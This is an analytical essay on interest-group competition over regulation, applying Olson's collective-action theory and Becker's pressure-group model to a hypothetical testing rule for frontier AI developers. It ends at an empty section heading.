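# Competition between organized interests over regulation, and whether safety advocates can offset frontier AI developers

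## The parties to a regulatory contest and what each stands to gain

Firms, consumers, unions and advocacy organizations compete to shape the rules that governments write for an industry. Economists and political scientists have studied this competition for decades, mostly in industries such as railroads, airlines and farming. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, are now in a similar contest with groups that want binding safety rules for them. The companies are few and rich, while the people a safety rule would protect are numerous and mostly occupied with other concerns. Whether advocacy groups can offset the companies' influence depends on how such contests work, starting with who decides what and who gains or loses from each decision.

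### What legislatures and regulators decide

In the United States, Congress passes statutes, executive agencies write and enforce specific rules under them, and courts settle what the law means. Congress may tell an agency to keep a product safe and let the agency decide what counts as safe, which firms must comply, who inspects them and how violations are penalized. An agency generally must publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone, and consider those comments before issuing the final version, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026).

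Legislators keep some control over agencies, mainly through the yearly budget, but that control tends to weaken. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, reasoned that a legislature makes law by bargaining among its members, and that this bargaining quickly becomes harder as the workload grows. Legislators therefore delegate more and supervise less over time. Interest groups get at least two chances to influence regulation, because a firm that loses in Congress can try again at the agency, often with fewer people watching.

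Firms sometimes want regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler listed four favors that an industry may seek from the state: cash subsidies, limits on the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in support of complementary ones), and help in fixing prices. Cash is often the least attractive because it draws in new firms that take a share, whereas limits on entry keep them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start between its creation in 1938 and the time Stigler wrote. A rule that looks like a technical standard can also limit competition. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana held trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only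 one.

### How groups move officials

Money is the most familiar means of influence. In Stigler's account, an industry that seeks regulation must bring a political party votes and resources. The resources include campaign contributions, the time executives spend raising funds, and jobs for party workers. Regulators do not run for office, so money tends to influence them indirectly, through the legislators who oversee them.

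Information matters more at the agency, where officials often know less about a product than the firm that makes it. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantive comments in 40 federal proceedings on AI. Businesses sent 709 of them, more than any other kind of commenter. Yet at equal length, comments from civil society organizations cited 2.3 times as many sources as those from businesses, and comments from universities 2.4 times as many. This is evidence against the idea that companies win by overwhelming regulators with references, but it is much weaker evidence about influence. A company's most useful knowledge may be in its own test results, which a count of citations does not capture, and agencies often cite comments without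 acting on them. Tran and colleagues report an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

An agency may cite a comment and then ignore it partly because answering critics on the record puts it in a better position when one of them sues. Litigation can overturn a rule or delay it for years, and a credible threat to sue may lead the agency to soften the rule before issuing it.

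Public campaigns try to influence what voters notice. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on political analysis, argues that groups seeking a narrow favor do best with speed and stealth, for instance by tucking the measure into a large bill, while their opponents do best with publicity. After a disaster, the roles change. Reformers press for a new rule while the public is briefly attentive, and the firms that would bear its cost call for more study, hoping that attention will drift.

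The influence of a prospective job on regulators is harder to trace. Posner pointed out that working at an agency raises what an official can later earn in private business, which helps explain why able people accept government pay. Officials won't necessarily go easy on future employers, since a reputation for slackness can hurt their chances of being hired. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, mention a member of the Federal Communications Commission who cast a pivotal vote in a series of decisions friendly to industry and, just over a year later, became a vice president at Comcast, which the commission regulated. They argue that improper influence is plausible in such a case, but that the sequence of events alone does not prove it.

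Specialists in AI policy tend to stress a less visible kind of influence, over which questions officials take up. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Of these, 15 named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy, and 10 named companies' influence over academic research. These counts reflect what experts worry about and do not measure how well each channel works.

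### Concentrated and diffuse interests

An interest in a policy is concentrated when a few parties each have much to gain or lose, and diffuse when many people each have little to gain or lose, even if the total is large. The U.S. sugar program, for example, keeps domestic prices high, in part by restricting imports. GAO's *Sugar Program* (2023), a review by the audit office of Congress, estimates that sugar farmers gain $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year. It puts the loss to consumers at $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, as the trade magazine Food Processing reported. That is seven to ten dollars for each of some 340 million Americans, an amount hardly anyone would notice on a grocery bill or write to Congress about.

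GAO estimates that consumers lose around $1 billion a year more than farmers gain. This difference is a deadweight cost, the part of the losers' loss that no winner receives. It arises because some buyers go without sugar they would have bought at a lower price, and because farmers use land and labor to grow sugar that the country could import for less.

Deadweight cost makes it puzzling that such programs survive. Stigler observed that if people could buy and sell votes, even an industry with majority support would fail to get its favor, because the minority would lose more than the majority gained and could outbid it. But there is no such market, and a voter has to take the time to learn what a sugar quota is and where each candidate stands on it, which is not worth doing for ten dollars a year. Voters who do learn can still leave the work of opposition to others, which economists call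 free riding.

Regulatory capture is regulation that serves an interest group at the public's expense. Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard than common usage, which often applies the term to any rule that an industry likes. They argue that anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could refute, and then show that policy moved away from it toward the industry and that the industry's deliberate action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new agency and policy, from weak capture, where regulation still does some net good. Industry influence was limited in the agencies that their contributors examined. Carpenter and Moss note that unions or activists could also capture regulation, since they may value safety or the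 environment more than the public at large does.

### From Stigler to Peltzman

For much of the twentieth century, economists explained regulation as the government's remedy for market failures such as monopoly or pollution. Posner recounts that by the early 1970s, research had undermined that view by finding that regulated industries were not especially monopolistic or harmful to outsiders, and that some had asked to be regulated. Political scientists had proposed that industries gradually take over the agencies created to control them, but they could not explain why an industry strong enough to do that would fail to stop the agency's creation. Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, industry acquires regulation, which then operates mainly for its benefit. He treated regulation as a good in a political market, which goes to a small group whose members each have a large stake. *Toward a More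 General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976) kept the political market but assumed that officials try to win as many votes as possible, net of those lost, from people on both sides.

Peltzman wrote the official's majority as

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

where N is the number of voters, n is the number who gain from the policy, f is the net probability that a gainer supports the official, and h is the net probability that a loser opposes. A larger transfer from losers to gainers raises both f and h. The official stops where one more dollar of transfer would lose as much support as it wins, and that point comes before the one that the gainers would choose. Near the price that would squeeze the most out of consumers, a further rise brings producers almost nothing but still angers the people who pay it. So even a victorious industry gets less than a perfect private cartel could deliver. An official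 may also split the groups, with a subsidized price for some consumers and a tax on some producers. On this account an agency will not, in general, serve one economic interest exclusively, and the opposition counts for something even when it loses.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

In the 1970s, the political scientist James Q. Wilson developed an account of how the contest over a regulation depends on how widely the regulation's costs and benefits are spread. He named the four resulting kinds of politics in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980).

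| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Costs concentrated | Interest-group politics: workplace safety rules, with unions against employers | Entrepreneurial politics: US automobile safety law of the 1960s |
| Costs diffuse | Client politics: the US sugar program | Majoritarian politics: the creation of Social Security in 1935 |

Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, reports that Wilson expected the beneficiaries in client politics and their agency to keep a low profile, to avoid provoking those who pay into organizing. Where both sides have concentrated stakes, Wilson expected neither to dominate for long. They would settle on something like a contract, keep trying to renegotiate it, and often go to court.

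Entrepreneurial politics is named for the entrepreneur, perhaps a legislator or a campaigner, who must start it on behalf of people who have not organized. The entrepreneur needs publicity, and the proposal usually attacks an identifiable evil, preferably one linked to a named company. Weakening the bill to reach a compromise takes away the moral appeal that attracted its support. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* holds that measures with organized opponents and unorganized supporters usually fail, but Congress did pass automobile safety legislation over the objections of well-organized businesses.

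At first sight, a safety rule for frontier developers belongs in the entrepreneurial cell. Its costs would fall on very few firms; *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the number of frontier projects at perhaps four. Its benefits would go to people who would otherwise have suffered from an accident or misuse, and they cannot know who they are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues, about privacy law, that firms lobby against costs that show up in their accounts, while nobody lobbies for benefits that no account records. The benefit of preventing an AI accident is similarly absent from any account.

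The placement is not fixed, though. The legal scholar Peter Schuck objected that people often do not know in advance how costs and benefits will fall, an objection that DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, calls crucial. The placement also depends on the starting point, an issue Gustavsson raised about Swedish taxes. Adopting a testing rule puts a concentrated cost on developers for a diffuse benefit. Once the rule is in force, repealing it would give developers a concentrated benefit at a diffuse cost, so the politics becomes client politics even though the same people and money are at stake.

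How a rule is drafted also affects who gains from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reviews studies finding that Europe's data-protection law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 percent and burdened smaller firms disproportionately. A safety rule with a similar tilt could shelter the largest developers from competition and give them a reason to want it. Because politics shapes the distribution of costs and benefits, *Assessing the Lay of the Land* sorts contests by whether each side has organized rather than by that distribution. Under this scheme, advocates who build an effective organization turn entrepreneurial politics into interest-group politics and improve their chances.

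### An invented testing rule

Suppose an agency proposes to require outside testing of every frontier model before release. Three developers would each lose $40 million in fees, staff time and delay, for a total of $120 million. Ten million people would each gain $20 from a lower risk of harm, for a total of $200 million. The rule would produce a net gain of $80 million. For simplicity, this example assumes that the testers make no profit and the developers pass none of their costs on to customers.

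These figures are all invented, and the $20 is the least certain. It could represent the gain to someone who would lose $20,000 in an accident and whose chance of that accident falls by one in a thousand. Nobody can measure such a change in risk with much confidence, and Tran and colleagues note that AI capabilities advance faster than evidence about their effects. A skeptic who thinks the tests would miss the real dangers might put the gain near zero, while someone who fears a catastrophe would put it far above $20. At $12 per person, the rule's benefits equal the developers' costs, and below that the rule does more harm than good.

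Even if everyone accepted the $20 figure, each developer would have two million times as much at stake as each member of the public. A developer could sensibly spend millions of dollars to stop the rule, while a citizen who took an hour to read it might already have given up more than the rule is worth to them.

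## Why a few firms organize more easily than a large public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why a developer would fight over the testing rule while most citizens would not. He argued that members of a large group may not act together even when they are all rational and want the same thing. Many political scientists before him had assumed that people would act on a shared interest much as one person acts on a private one.

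### Olson's premises

His argument starts with the kind of benefit lobbying produces. A tariff protects every firm in the industry, including those that did nothing to obtain it. Olson called such a benefit a collective good, meaning that if anyone in a group has it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the others. Repealing the tariff would likewise be a collective good for the industry's customers, so what counts as a collective good depends on the group.

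Each member weighs the cost of contributing against its own share of the benefit. A member who pays for half of a campaign keeps only a small share of the gains. Members therefore stop contributing well before the group would want them to, and each member's share tends to shrink as the group grows.

Olson thought members of a small group might pay dues for fear that, if they didn't, everyone else would stop too and the organization would collapse, since people in a small group notice who has paid. In a large group, one missing payment leaves everyone else's burden practically unchanged, so nobody reacts to it. He compared a member who pays anyway to a farmer who grows less wheat to keep the price up. The farmer loses sales, but the price stays the same and other farmers carry on as before. Large groups also cost more to organize, because someone has to find the members, negotiate who pays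 what and staff an office before the group obtains anything.

Olson concluded that members of a large group will not support a lobby unless someone compels them to contribute or rewards them separately for doing so. As evidence that loyalty alone is not enough, he noted that no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions, even though governments can appeal to patriotism and provide law and order that nearly everyone needs.

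The difficulty continues after a law passes. Stroup, in *Free Riders and Collective Action Revisited*, argues that keeping a government program directed at the public interest is a collective good. Defense contractors follow each procurement decision closely, while a citizen who studied the same decision would do all the work and share the savings with the entire country. A testing rule would need similar attention for years, whenever the agency chose a test or granted an exemption.

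### When one member pays for everyone

Some groups get their collective good without any organization, and Olson worked out the condition for this. Let V be the gain to the whole group, C the cost of obtaining it, and F the fraction of the gain that goes to one particular member. That member will profit from paying the entire cost alone if

F × V > C

Suppose that $10 million of lobbying lowers the chance that the agency adopts the testing rule by 30 percentage points. The rule would cost the three developers $120 million in total, so the lobbying is worth 30 percent of that to them, or $36 million, which is $12 million each. Any one of them could pay the whole $10 million and still gain $2 million, and the other two would each gain $12 million without paying.

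Suppose that $10 million spent in favor of the rule would raise its chances by the same 30 points, with every dollar contributing equally. That increase would be worth $60 million to the public, considerably more than the developers' $36 million. But a citizen who gives $1 raises the chance of a $20 gain by only three in a hundred million, which is worth $0.0000006. If all ten million people gave a dollar, each would gain $6 on average, but each would do better still by keeping the dollar while the others paid.

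Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain by paying the full cost alone, as the developers would here. If the campaign cost $15 million, no developer would pay for it alone, but all three would profit from splitting the bill. They would then be an intermediate group, which is small enough for members to notice who contributes but may or may not reach an agreement. The public is a latent group, in which no single contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone, so members don't use their potential power unless something else induces them to act.

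Firms free ride too. A developer paying alone will stop when another dollar of lobbying brings it less than a dollar, even though that dollar would still bring the three developers nearly three dollars in total. The burden can fall unevenly. If one developer stood to lose $60 million and the others $30 million each, only the first would gain enough to fund the $10 million campaign alone, and the other two would have little reason to contribute. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. A privileged group may also do nothing for a while if each member is waiting for another to pay.

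George Stigler pointed out in *Free Riders and Collective Action* (1974) that a firm that stays out of its trade association gives up its say over what the association asks for. Firms with distinctive products therefore have a reason to take part even when they could benefit from the lobbying without contributing. For example, an AI developer that lets anyone download its models may want different testing terms from one that only sells access to them. If it leaves the lobbying to its rival, it may get a rule written for the rival's business.

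### Selective incentives and lobbying as a by-product

Olson used selective incentives to explain why some large groups, such as doctors and union members, do have powerful lobbies. These are rewards only for people who contribute to the group, or penalties only for those who don't. An organization that only lobbies cannot legally compel membership and has nothing to sell. An organization that people join for other reasons can spend part of their dues on lobbying, which is then a by-product of its main business.

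The American Medical Association was one of Olson's main examples. At the time, members of its local societies got help defending malpractice suits, including colleagues willing to testify for them, and the association published journals that doctors wanted. In a Michigan survey that Olson cites, 89 percent of doctors received the association's journal, while fewer than 30 percent read any medical literature besides that journal and those of the state societies. University professors had no political lobby as strong. Olson thought this was mainly because independent learned societies ran their journals and conferences, which left the professors' association with little to withhold from nonmembers. Unions had a stronger hold on their members because many employers had agreed to hire or keep only workers who belonged.

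Social pressure can also get people to contribute, since friends can shun someone who won't help. But it works mainly among people who know each other, and Olson expected it to support a large organization only if that organization was a federation of small local groups.

Business needs such devices less, because many industries contain only a few large firms. Of the 1,247 lobbying organizations in a congressional index from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. That fits Olson's theory, but businesses also have more money than most groups, and the count does not show how often they win.

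### Whether larger groups really do worse

Olson's claim about size depends on how the burden of contributing grows as people contribute more. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) models several groups competing for a prize, with each group's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. It assumes that each further unit of effort is a greater burden on the contributor than the one before. This is realistic for time, since the tenth hour of campaigning in a week displaces something more valuable than the first, and for people who give from a limited income. It fits a rich firm less well, because the firm can often raise another million dollars about as cheaply as the last.

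Suppose the members of a group must divide the prize equally, the case most favorable to Olson's argument. If the group doubles in size, each member's share halves. When the burden of an extra unit of effort rises in proportion to effort, each member then gives half as much, and the group's total stays the same. When the burden rises faster than that, each member's effort falls by less than half, and the larger group becomes more likely to win. Safety does not shrink as more people share it, and for such a prize the larger group has the advantage if the burden of extra effort rises at all. Each member still gives less than in a smaller group, but the greater number of members more than makes up for it. Esteban and Ray show, however, that when members divide a prize of fixed size, those in larger groups end up with less each, even if their group wins more often.

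Their comparison holds the prize equal across groups, whereas a developer in the testing example has far more at stake than a citizen. It is possible to put these unequal stakes into their equations. Let α be the percentage by which the cost of an extra unit of effort rises when effort rises by 1 percent, and assume that it is the same for firms and citizens. The public's total effort, divided by that of the developers, is then

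R = [(10,000,000 / 3)^α × (20 / 40,000,000)]^(1/(1 + α))

and the public wins with probability R / (1 + R). If extra effort always costs the same (α = 0), the public's chance is about one in two million. At α = 0.5 it is roughly 1 percent. At α = 1 it reaches 56 percent, because the contest then depends on each side's total stake, and the public's $200 million exceeds the developers' $120 million.

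The result at α = 1 requires that the first bit of effort be almost no burden, but a citizen must spend time learning about the rule and finding an organization before giving anything. Olson allowed that people ignore burdens below a certain threshold, and he used this to explain why many people who would never give money to a political party still vote for it. So a large group should do better with acts that take little effort, such as voting or signing a petition, than with ones that take substantial money or time.

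A large public may also not need most of its members to take part. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that the effect of group size depends on whether the good costs more to provide when more people share it. A law costs about the same to pass whether it protects one million people or ten million. For goods like this, they expect larger groups to act more often, because they have more resources and are more likely to contain a critical mass of highly interested and resourceful people, who can keep a campaign going even if the rest free ride.

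Field evidence on whether smaller groups organize more easily is mixed. *Group Size and Collective Action* examines 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that organize the monitoring of community forests, and finds that medium-sized villages did much better than small or large ones. But many people know each other even in a large village, so the study has little bearing on a public of ten million strangers.

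### Experiments with groups of up to 100

As a group grows, the return each member gets from their own contribution usually changes too. Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of this return from the effect of group size. Isaac and Walker (1988) did this with groups of four and ten in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*. They found that people contributed less when their individual return was lower, but found no effect of group size alone.

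*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the work to groups of 40 and 100. In most of its experiments, students received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. A student earned one cent for each token kept. If the student put a token in a group account instead, every member of the group, including the giver, received a fixed return of 0.75, 0.30 or 0.03 cents. The giver always lost money on the token, so a student who cared only about earnings should have given nothing. Yet at a return of 0.30 cents, each token given in a group of 100 earned the group 30 cents in total. Most students received course credit in proportion to their winnings, and the rest received cash.

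| Return to each member, in cents per token given | Effect of group size on giving |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | No clear difference among groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 |
| 0.30 | Groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10 |
| 0.03 | Tested only in groups of 40, where giving fell over the rounds, much as it did in small groups at 0.30 |

In the later rounds, groups of 100 still gave 30 to 40 percent of their tokens. That figure counts students who failed to log in as giving nothing, and they were 35 to 45 percent of the group by then, so the students who took part gave much more. In the final round, nearly 40 percent of the members of these groups gave nothing and another 15 to 20 percent gave everything. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, a 2018 working paper that also used groups of up to 100, found that large groups could provide a collective good as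 well as small ones even when one person's contribution had an almost negligible effect.

This is good evidence that large group size alone does not destroy cooperation, but it is weaker evidence about national politics. The citizen's return of $0.0000006 on the dollar is 50,000 times smaller than the lowest return that Isaac and colleagues tested. Their students also received the tokens for free, already had an account to pay into and faced no opponent. Giving also tended to fade, which matters because a campaign for regulation may have to last for years. In two 40-round experiments with groups of ten, contributions fell from 57.5 percent of tokens to 6.8 percent.

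### People who care about more than their own share

The arithmetic so far assumes that people count only their own gains. Olson claimed that his conclusion holds even without this assumption. He wrote that a rational altruist would not make a sacrifice that had no perceptible effect on anyone, just as a sensible person would not fight a flood with a pail.

This is one of the weakest steps in the book. An effect too small for anyone to perceive can still be worth its cost when added up over everyone who receives it. In the testing example, a dollar given in support of the rule produces an expected benefit of only $0.0000006 for each citizen, but $6 across all ten million. Giving is therefore worthwhile for anyone who values a stranger's dollar at more than about 17 cents of their own.

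Fear of a catastrophe strengthens this motive, though mostly through concern for other people. Suppose someone believes the rule would lower everyone's risk of death by one in a thousand, and values that reduction at $10,000 per person rather than $20. The donor's own return on a dollar is still only $0.0003, but the return to all ten million people is $3,000, so even a faint concern for strangers would justify the gift. Similarly, Olson wrote in a footnote that if members of a utopian movement expect an infinite benefit, even a minute share of it could exceed the cost of contributing. The same reasoning applies to people who expect AI to bring enormous benefits and think the rule would delay them.

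Altruists can also free ride on one another. A person who wants only that the public be safe is just as happy if somebody else pays for it. People give more reliably when they value the act of giving itself, a motive economists call warm glow. Olson accepted that guilt and self-respect could work as selective incentives, since they affect those who shirk differently from those who contribute. But he declined to rely on them, because if every gift can be explained by the good feeling it brings, no behavior could refute the theory. His predictions are therefore most useful for groups that seek money for their own members, and he said they offered less insight into philanthropic and religious organizations. Many safety advocates are more like philanthropists than like a wheat growers' association.

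### How diffuse interests organize

For his 1983 article *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, the political scientist Jack Walker surveyed several hundred national associations and found that most citizen groups had started with money from outside their eventual membership. The money came from patrons such as foundations, wealthy individuals, government agencies and existing associations, many of which kept paying afterwards. A patron covers the cost of organizing before there are any members to share it, which removes the obstacle that Olson identified.

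Someone also has to put the money to use. Robert Salisbury's *An Exchange Theory of Interest Groups* (1969) describes the founder of a group as an entrepreneur who invests in a set of benefits and offers them to members in return for dues. The benefits can be material, or they can be companionship or the satisfaction of seeing one's values expressed in public. Expressing values takes few resources, so groups that offer mainly this are easy to start, but their members can also leave easily. The entrepreneurs in James Q. Wilson's entrepreneurial politics may have no dues-paying members and depend on publicity instead.

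Elected politicians can play this part themselves. In an appendix added in 1971, Olson discussed the economist Richard Wagner's point that politicians who want votes may propose laws for groups with no lobby. Olson agreed that this happens but thought that organized groups still had a large advantage. He also doubted that an entrepreneur could bargain with the members of a large group one by one. To build a lasting organization, the entrepreneur would have to find selective incentives. Russell Hardin, another theorist of collective action, thought that entrepreneurship explains why groups continue better than why they form, according to notes on his book at adambrown.info. Walker's patrons help explain how groups form.

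Gunnar Trumbull went further in his 2012 book *Strength in Numbers*, arguing that organization is not the main difficulty for diffuse interests. His cases from Europe and the United States include consumer credit and the regulation of medicines. Officials tend to suspect a concentrated industry of asking for a favor, but they start with some presumption that a claim on behalf of consumers or patients serves the public. Groups with few resources can use this legitimacy to build coalitions with regulators, and sometimes with part of the industry. Successful cases show that weakly organized interests can win, but not how often they do, since many diffuse interests with no champion never produce a contest to study.

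### What to expect of a cause with a few large donors

A rich donor can turn a latent group into something close to a privileged one. Suppose a donor values each dollar of public benefit at 20 cents. Raising the testing rule's chance of passing by 30 percentage points is worth $60 million to the public, so it is worth $12 million to the donor. Lowering that chance by 30 points is worth the same amount to one developer. The donor will therefore pay the $10 million alone. The advocates don't have to recruit ten million members, and they can hire lawyers and lobbyists as quickly as the company does.

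Such funding is less secure than a company's. A developer has a new reason to lobby whenever a proposal threatens its profits. A donor can lose interest, lose money or decide that another cause matters more, and any of these could close an organization with one main funder. Donors who agree also face the problem that Olson found among firms. Each would like another to pay, and the one who cares most will probably pay the most.

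The organization then answers mainly to whoever funds it. Its staff may want to protect the public, but the public did not hire them and cannot cut their budget. If the donor's main worry is a rare catastrophe while most people worry about fraud or losing their jobs, the organization will probably work on the catastrophe. The donor may be right about which danger is worse, but the public has no simple way to object.

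A mass membership would not necessarily fix this. Olson observed that when people join for the insurance or the journal, leaders can take political positions that many members dislike without losing those members. Small donors who give only because they support the cause have more control, since they can leave as soon as they stop agreeing. But according to his theory, they are also the hardest people to recruit.

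A group that relies on a few donors can lose some of the legitimacy that Trumbull describes, because opponents can portray it as one more concentrated interest. Donors also bring few votes. Legislators will learn little from the size of an advocacy group's budget about whether their constituents care about a testing rule, and may give more weight to unions, churches or professional associations that support the rule and have members in their districts.

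## Becker's model of competing pressure groups

A group's chance of getting the policy it wants depends on how well it organizes and how hard its opponents push. The economist Gary Becker modeled this contest in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) and developed the model in *Public policies, pressure groups, and dead weight costs* (1985). He concluded that a wasteful policy is at a political disadvantage, because waste gives its supporters less reason to lobby for it and gives the people who would pay for it more reason to oppose it. If he was right, a safety rule whose benefits exceed its costs has some political advantage, even against rich opponents.

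### Two groups and one budget

The simplest version of the model has two groups. The government taxes every member of one and subsidizes every member of the other. Tax revenue must equal the cost of the subsidy, so neither group can improve its position without affecting the other.

Both the tax and the subsidy create deadweight cost. Taxpayers lose more than the government collects, because some of them work less or buy less to avoid the tax. Recipients gain less than the government pays out, because they change their behavior to qualify for more, as when a farmer plants poor land to collect a payment on the crop. Becker assumed that each further dollar of transfer wastes at least as much as the one before. In the textbook case of straight-line supply and demand curves, doubling a per-unit subsidy quadruples the waste.

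Each group spends money and time on activities such as lobbying, campaign contributions and advertising to produce what Becker called pressure. How much pressure a group produces with the same spending depends on its size and on how well it limits free riding.

An influence function then turns the pressure from both groups into a tax and a subsidy. Because the budget must balance, each extra dollar of subsidy requires an extra dollar of tax, so the two groups' influence sums to zero. Becker did not describe the elections, committee votes and agency decisions between pressure and policy. He and Casey Mulligan restated the model in a chapter of Hall and Khoo's *Essays on Government Growth* (2021), assuming only that more pressure helps the group exerting it, with diminishing returns.

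### When each group stops spending

Each group takes the other's spending as given and keeps spending until another dollar brings it only a dollar's worth of benefit. In simplified notation, the conditions in Becker and Mulligan's chapter are

g × (1 − w) = 1 for recipients

h × (1 + k) = 1 for taxpayers

Here g is the extra subsidy recipients get by spending one more dollar on politics, and w is the fraction of the last dollar of subsidy that they lose to deadweight cost. For taxpayers, h is the tax they avoid by spending one more dollar on politics, and k is the deadweight cost to them of the last dollar of tax.

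Suppose that w is 0.10 and k is 0.25. Recipients value the last dollar of subsidy at 90 cents, so they stop lobbying once another dollar of lobbying would bring them less than $1.11 in subsidy. Taxpayers lose $1.25 for every dollar the government collects, so they keep lobbying as long as another dollar of lobbying averts at least 80 cents of tax. Taxpayers therefore have more reason to lobby over a given dollar than recipients do. In equilibrium, the last dollar of lobbying brings recipients $1.11 in subsidy and averts 80 cents of tax for taxpayers, so neither group could gain by changing its spending alone.

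### What makes a group successful

A group that becomes better at producing pressure, for instance by reducing free riding, wins a larger subsidy or a lower tax. But its success depends on its skill relative to its opponents', so a group with many free riders can still win if free riding is worse on the other side. If both sides hire better lobbyists, they may spend more without changing the policy much.

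Higher deadweight costs reduce the subsidy. If w rises, recipients need a larger return on each dollar of lobbying and spend less. If k rises, taxpayers accept a smaller return and spend more. *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium* (Bullock, 2008) illustrates this with an invented farm program. Raising farmers' income by $60 wastes $20 when supply responds moderately to price, but $38.25 when it responds more strongly, because the subsidy then draws more land and labor away from better uses. Becker's model predicts a smaller transfer to farmers in the second case. Bullock suggests that this may be why governments support the prices of crops, which need scarce land, more often than the price of pencils, which any new factory could make.

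Group size matters even apart from free riding. Spreading a tax over more people lowers the amount each person pays, which reduces the waste caused by the last dollar collected, so a large group has less reason to resist. Becker therefore expected successful groups to be small compared with the groups that pay for their subsidies.

Some policies, such as a pollution limit that does more good than harm, raise total output and so have a negative deadweight cost. The winners gain more than the losers lose, so they have more reason to push for the policy than the losers have to resist it. Becker used this to reconcile two views of government that economists had treated as rivals. In his model, competition among groups leads governments to correct market failures and also to favor the politically powerful.

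### The testing rule as a contest

Becker left his influence functions general, so they can't produce numbers by themselves. The simple contest that Esteban and Ray used, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, can stand in for them. One important difference is that the winner of this contest takes everything, whereas Becker's groups move a tax up or down by degrees.

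Let P be what the organized supporters of the testing rule would gain if it passed, and D what the developers would lose. If supporters spend x and developers spend y, the supporters' expected gain is

P × x/(x + y) − x

Another dollar from the supporters raises their chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so they stop spending when

P × y/(x + y)² = 1

Developers likewise stop when

D × x/(x + y)² = 1

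Together these conditions imply that x/y = P/D, meaning that each side spends in proportion to its stake. It follows that

chance that the rule passes = P/(P + D)

total spending = P × D/(P + D)

Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, give the same formulas for contests between groups. Applied to the testing rule, with amounts in millions of dollars, they produce these results:

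| Case | Supporters' organized stake | Developers' stake | Chance the rule passes | Supporters spend | Developers spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole public organizes | 200 | 120 | 62.5% | 46.9 | 28.1 |
| A tenth of the public's stake is organized | 20 | 120 | 14% | 2.4 | 14.7 |
| A tenth is organized and the harm doubles | 40 | 120 | 25% | 7.5 | 22.5 |

The rule usually passes if the whole public organizes, because the public then outspends the developers. It fails six times in seven if only a tenth of the public's stake is organized. Supporters would have to organize 60 percent of the public's stake to have an even chance.

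Doubling the harm that the rule prevents raises its net value from $80 million to $280 million, but raises its chance of passing only from 14 to 25 percent. Halving the developers' costs would have the same effect on the odds, which depend only on the ratio of the two stakes. Advocates may find it easier to design a cheaper test than to convince the public that the danger is twice as great.

The developers also spend only about half as much against weak opposition as against a fully organized public. A company may therefore have a small lobbying budget because it expects an easy win, even if it cares a lot about the rule.

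### How far competition favors efficient policy

Becker claimed only that policies that raise efficiency are more likely to be adopted than those that lower it. Even when everyone is organized, the testing rule fails in three contests out of eight. If the public stood to gain only $60 million, the rule would do more harm than good but would still pass a third of the time. Becker and Mulligan say that the equilibrium in their model can have too much or too little government.

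Unequal organization weakens the claim further. According to Hillman and Ursprung, Toke Aidt showed in 2003 that Becker's reasoning is consistent only if every group is organized and active. Taxpayers may prefer to stay passive, and Aidt found that they are most tempted to do so when a policy is especially wasteful, so inefficient policies can win. In *Reform for Sale*, Lefebvre and Martimort also find that the weaker of two opposed groups may stay out of a contest.

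This could happen with the testing rule. With a tenth of the public organized, the supporters spend about $2.4 million for a 14 percent chance of gaining $20 million. That chance is worth about $2.9 million, so their expected net gain is roughly $400,000. If opening an office and recruiting members costs more than this, they would do better not to enter, and the developers could then block the rule for almost nothing.

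The economist Donald Wittman defended the efficiency of democratic politics against this kind of objection. Bryan Caplan's lecture notes summarize Wittman's view that unequal political power is no more an argument against efficiency than unequal economic power. Power may determine who gets more, but both sides still gain by avoiding waste. If rent control costs landlords more than it benefits tenants, representatives of the two groups can agree to repeal it in exchange for a payment to tenants. A politician can also help people who are scattered and bear small burdens by offering to repeal many of those burdens in one bill.

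The public could strike such a bargain over the testing rule by covering the developers' $120 million cost through taxes. Each person would pay $12 and still be $8 better off. Even if each dollar of tax raised cost taxpayers $1.25, each would pay $15 for a benefit worth $20. The developers would have no financial reason to object, so public funding for safety tests may be easier to pass than a rule that makes companies pay. But somebody has to propose the bargain on the public's behalf, and the developers have little reason to do so when they expect to win anyway. Wittman's argument is more convincing when both sides already have representatives negotiating.

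### Disguised transfers

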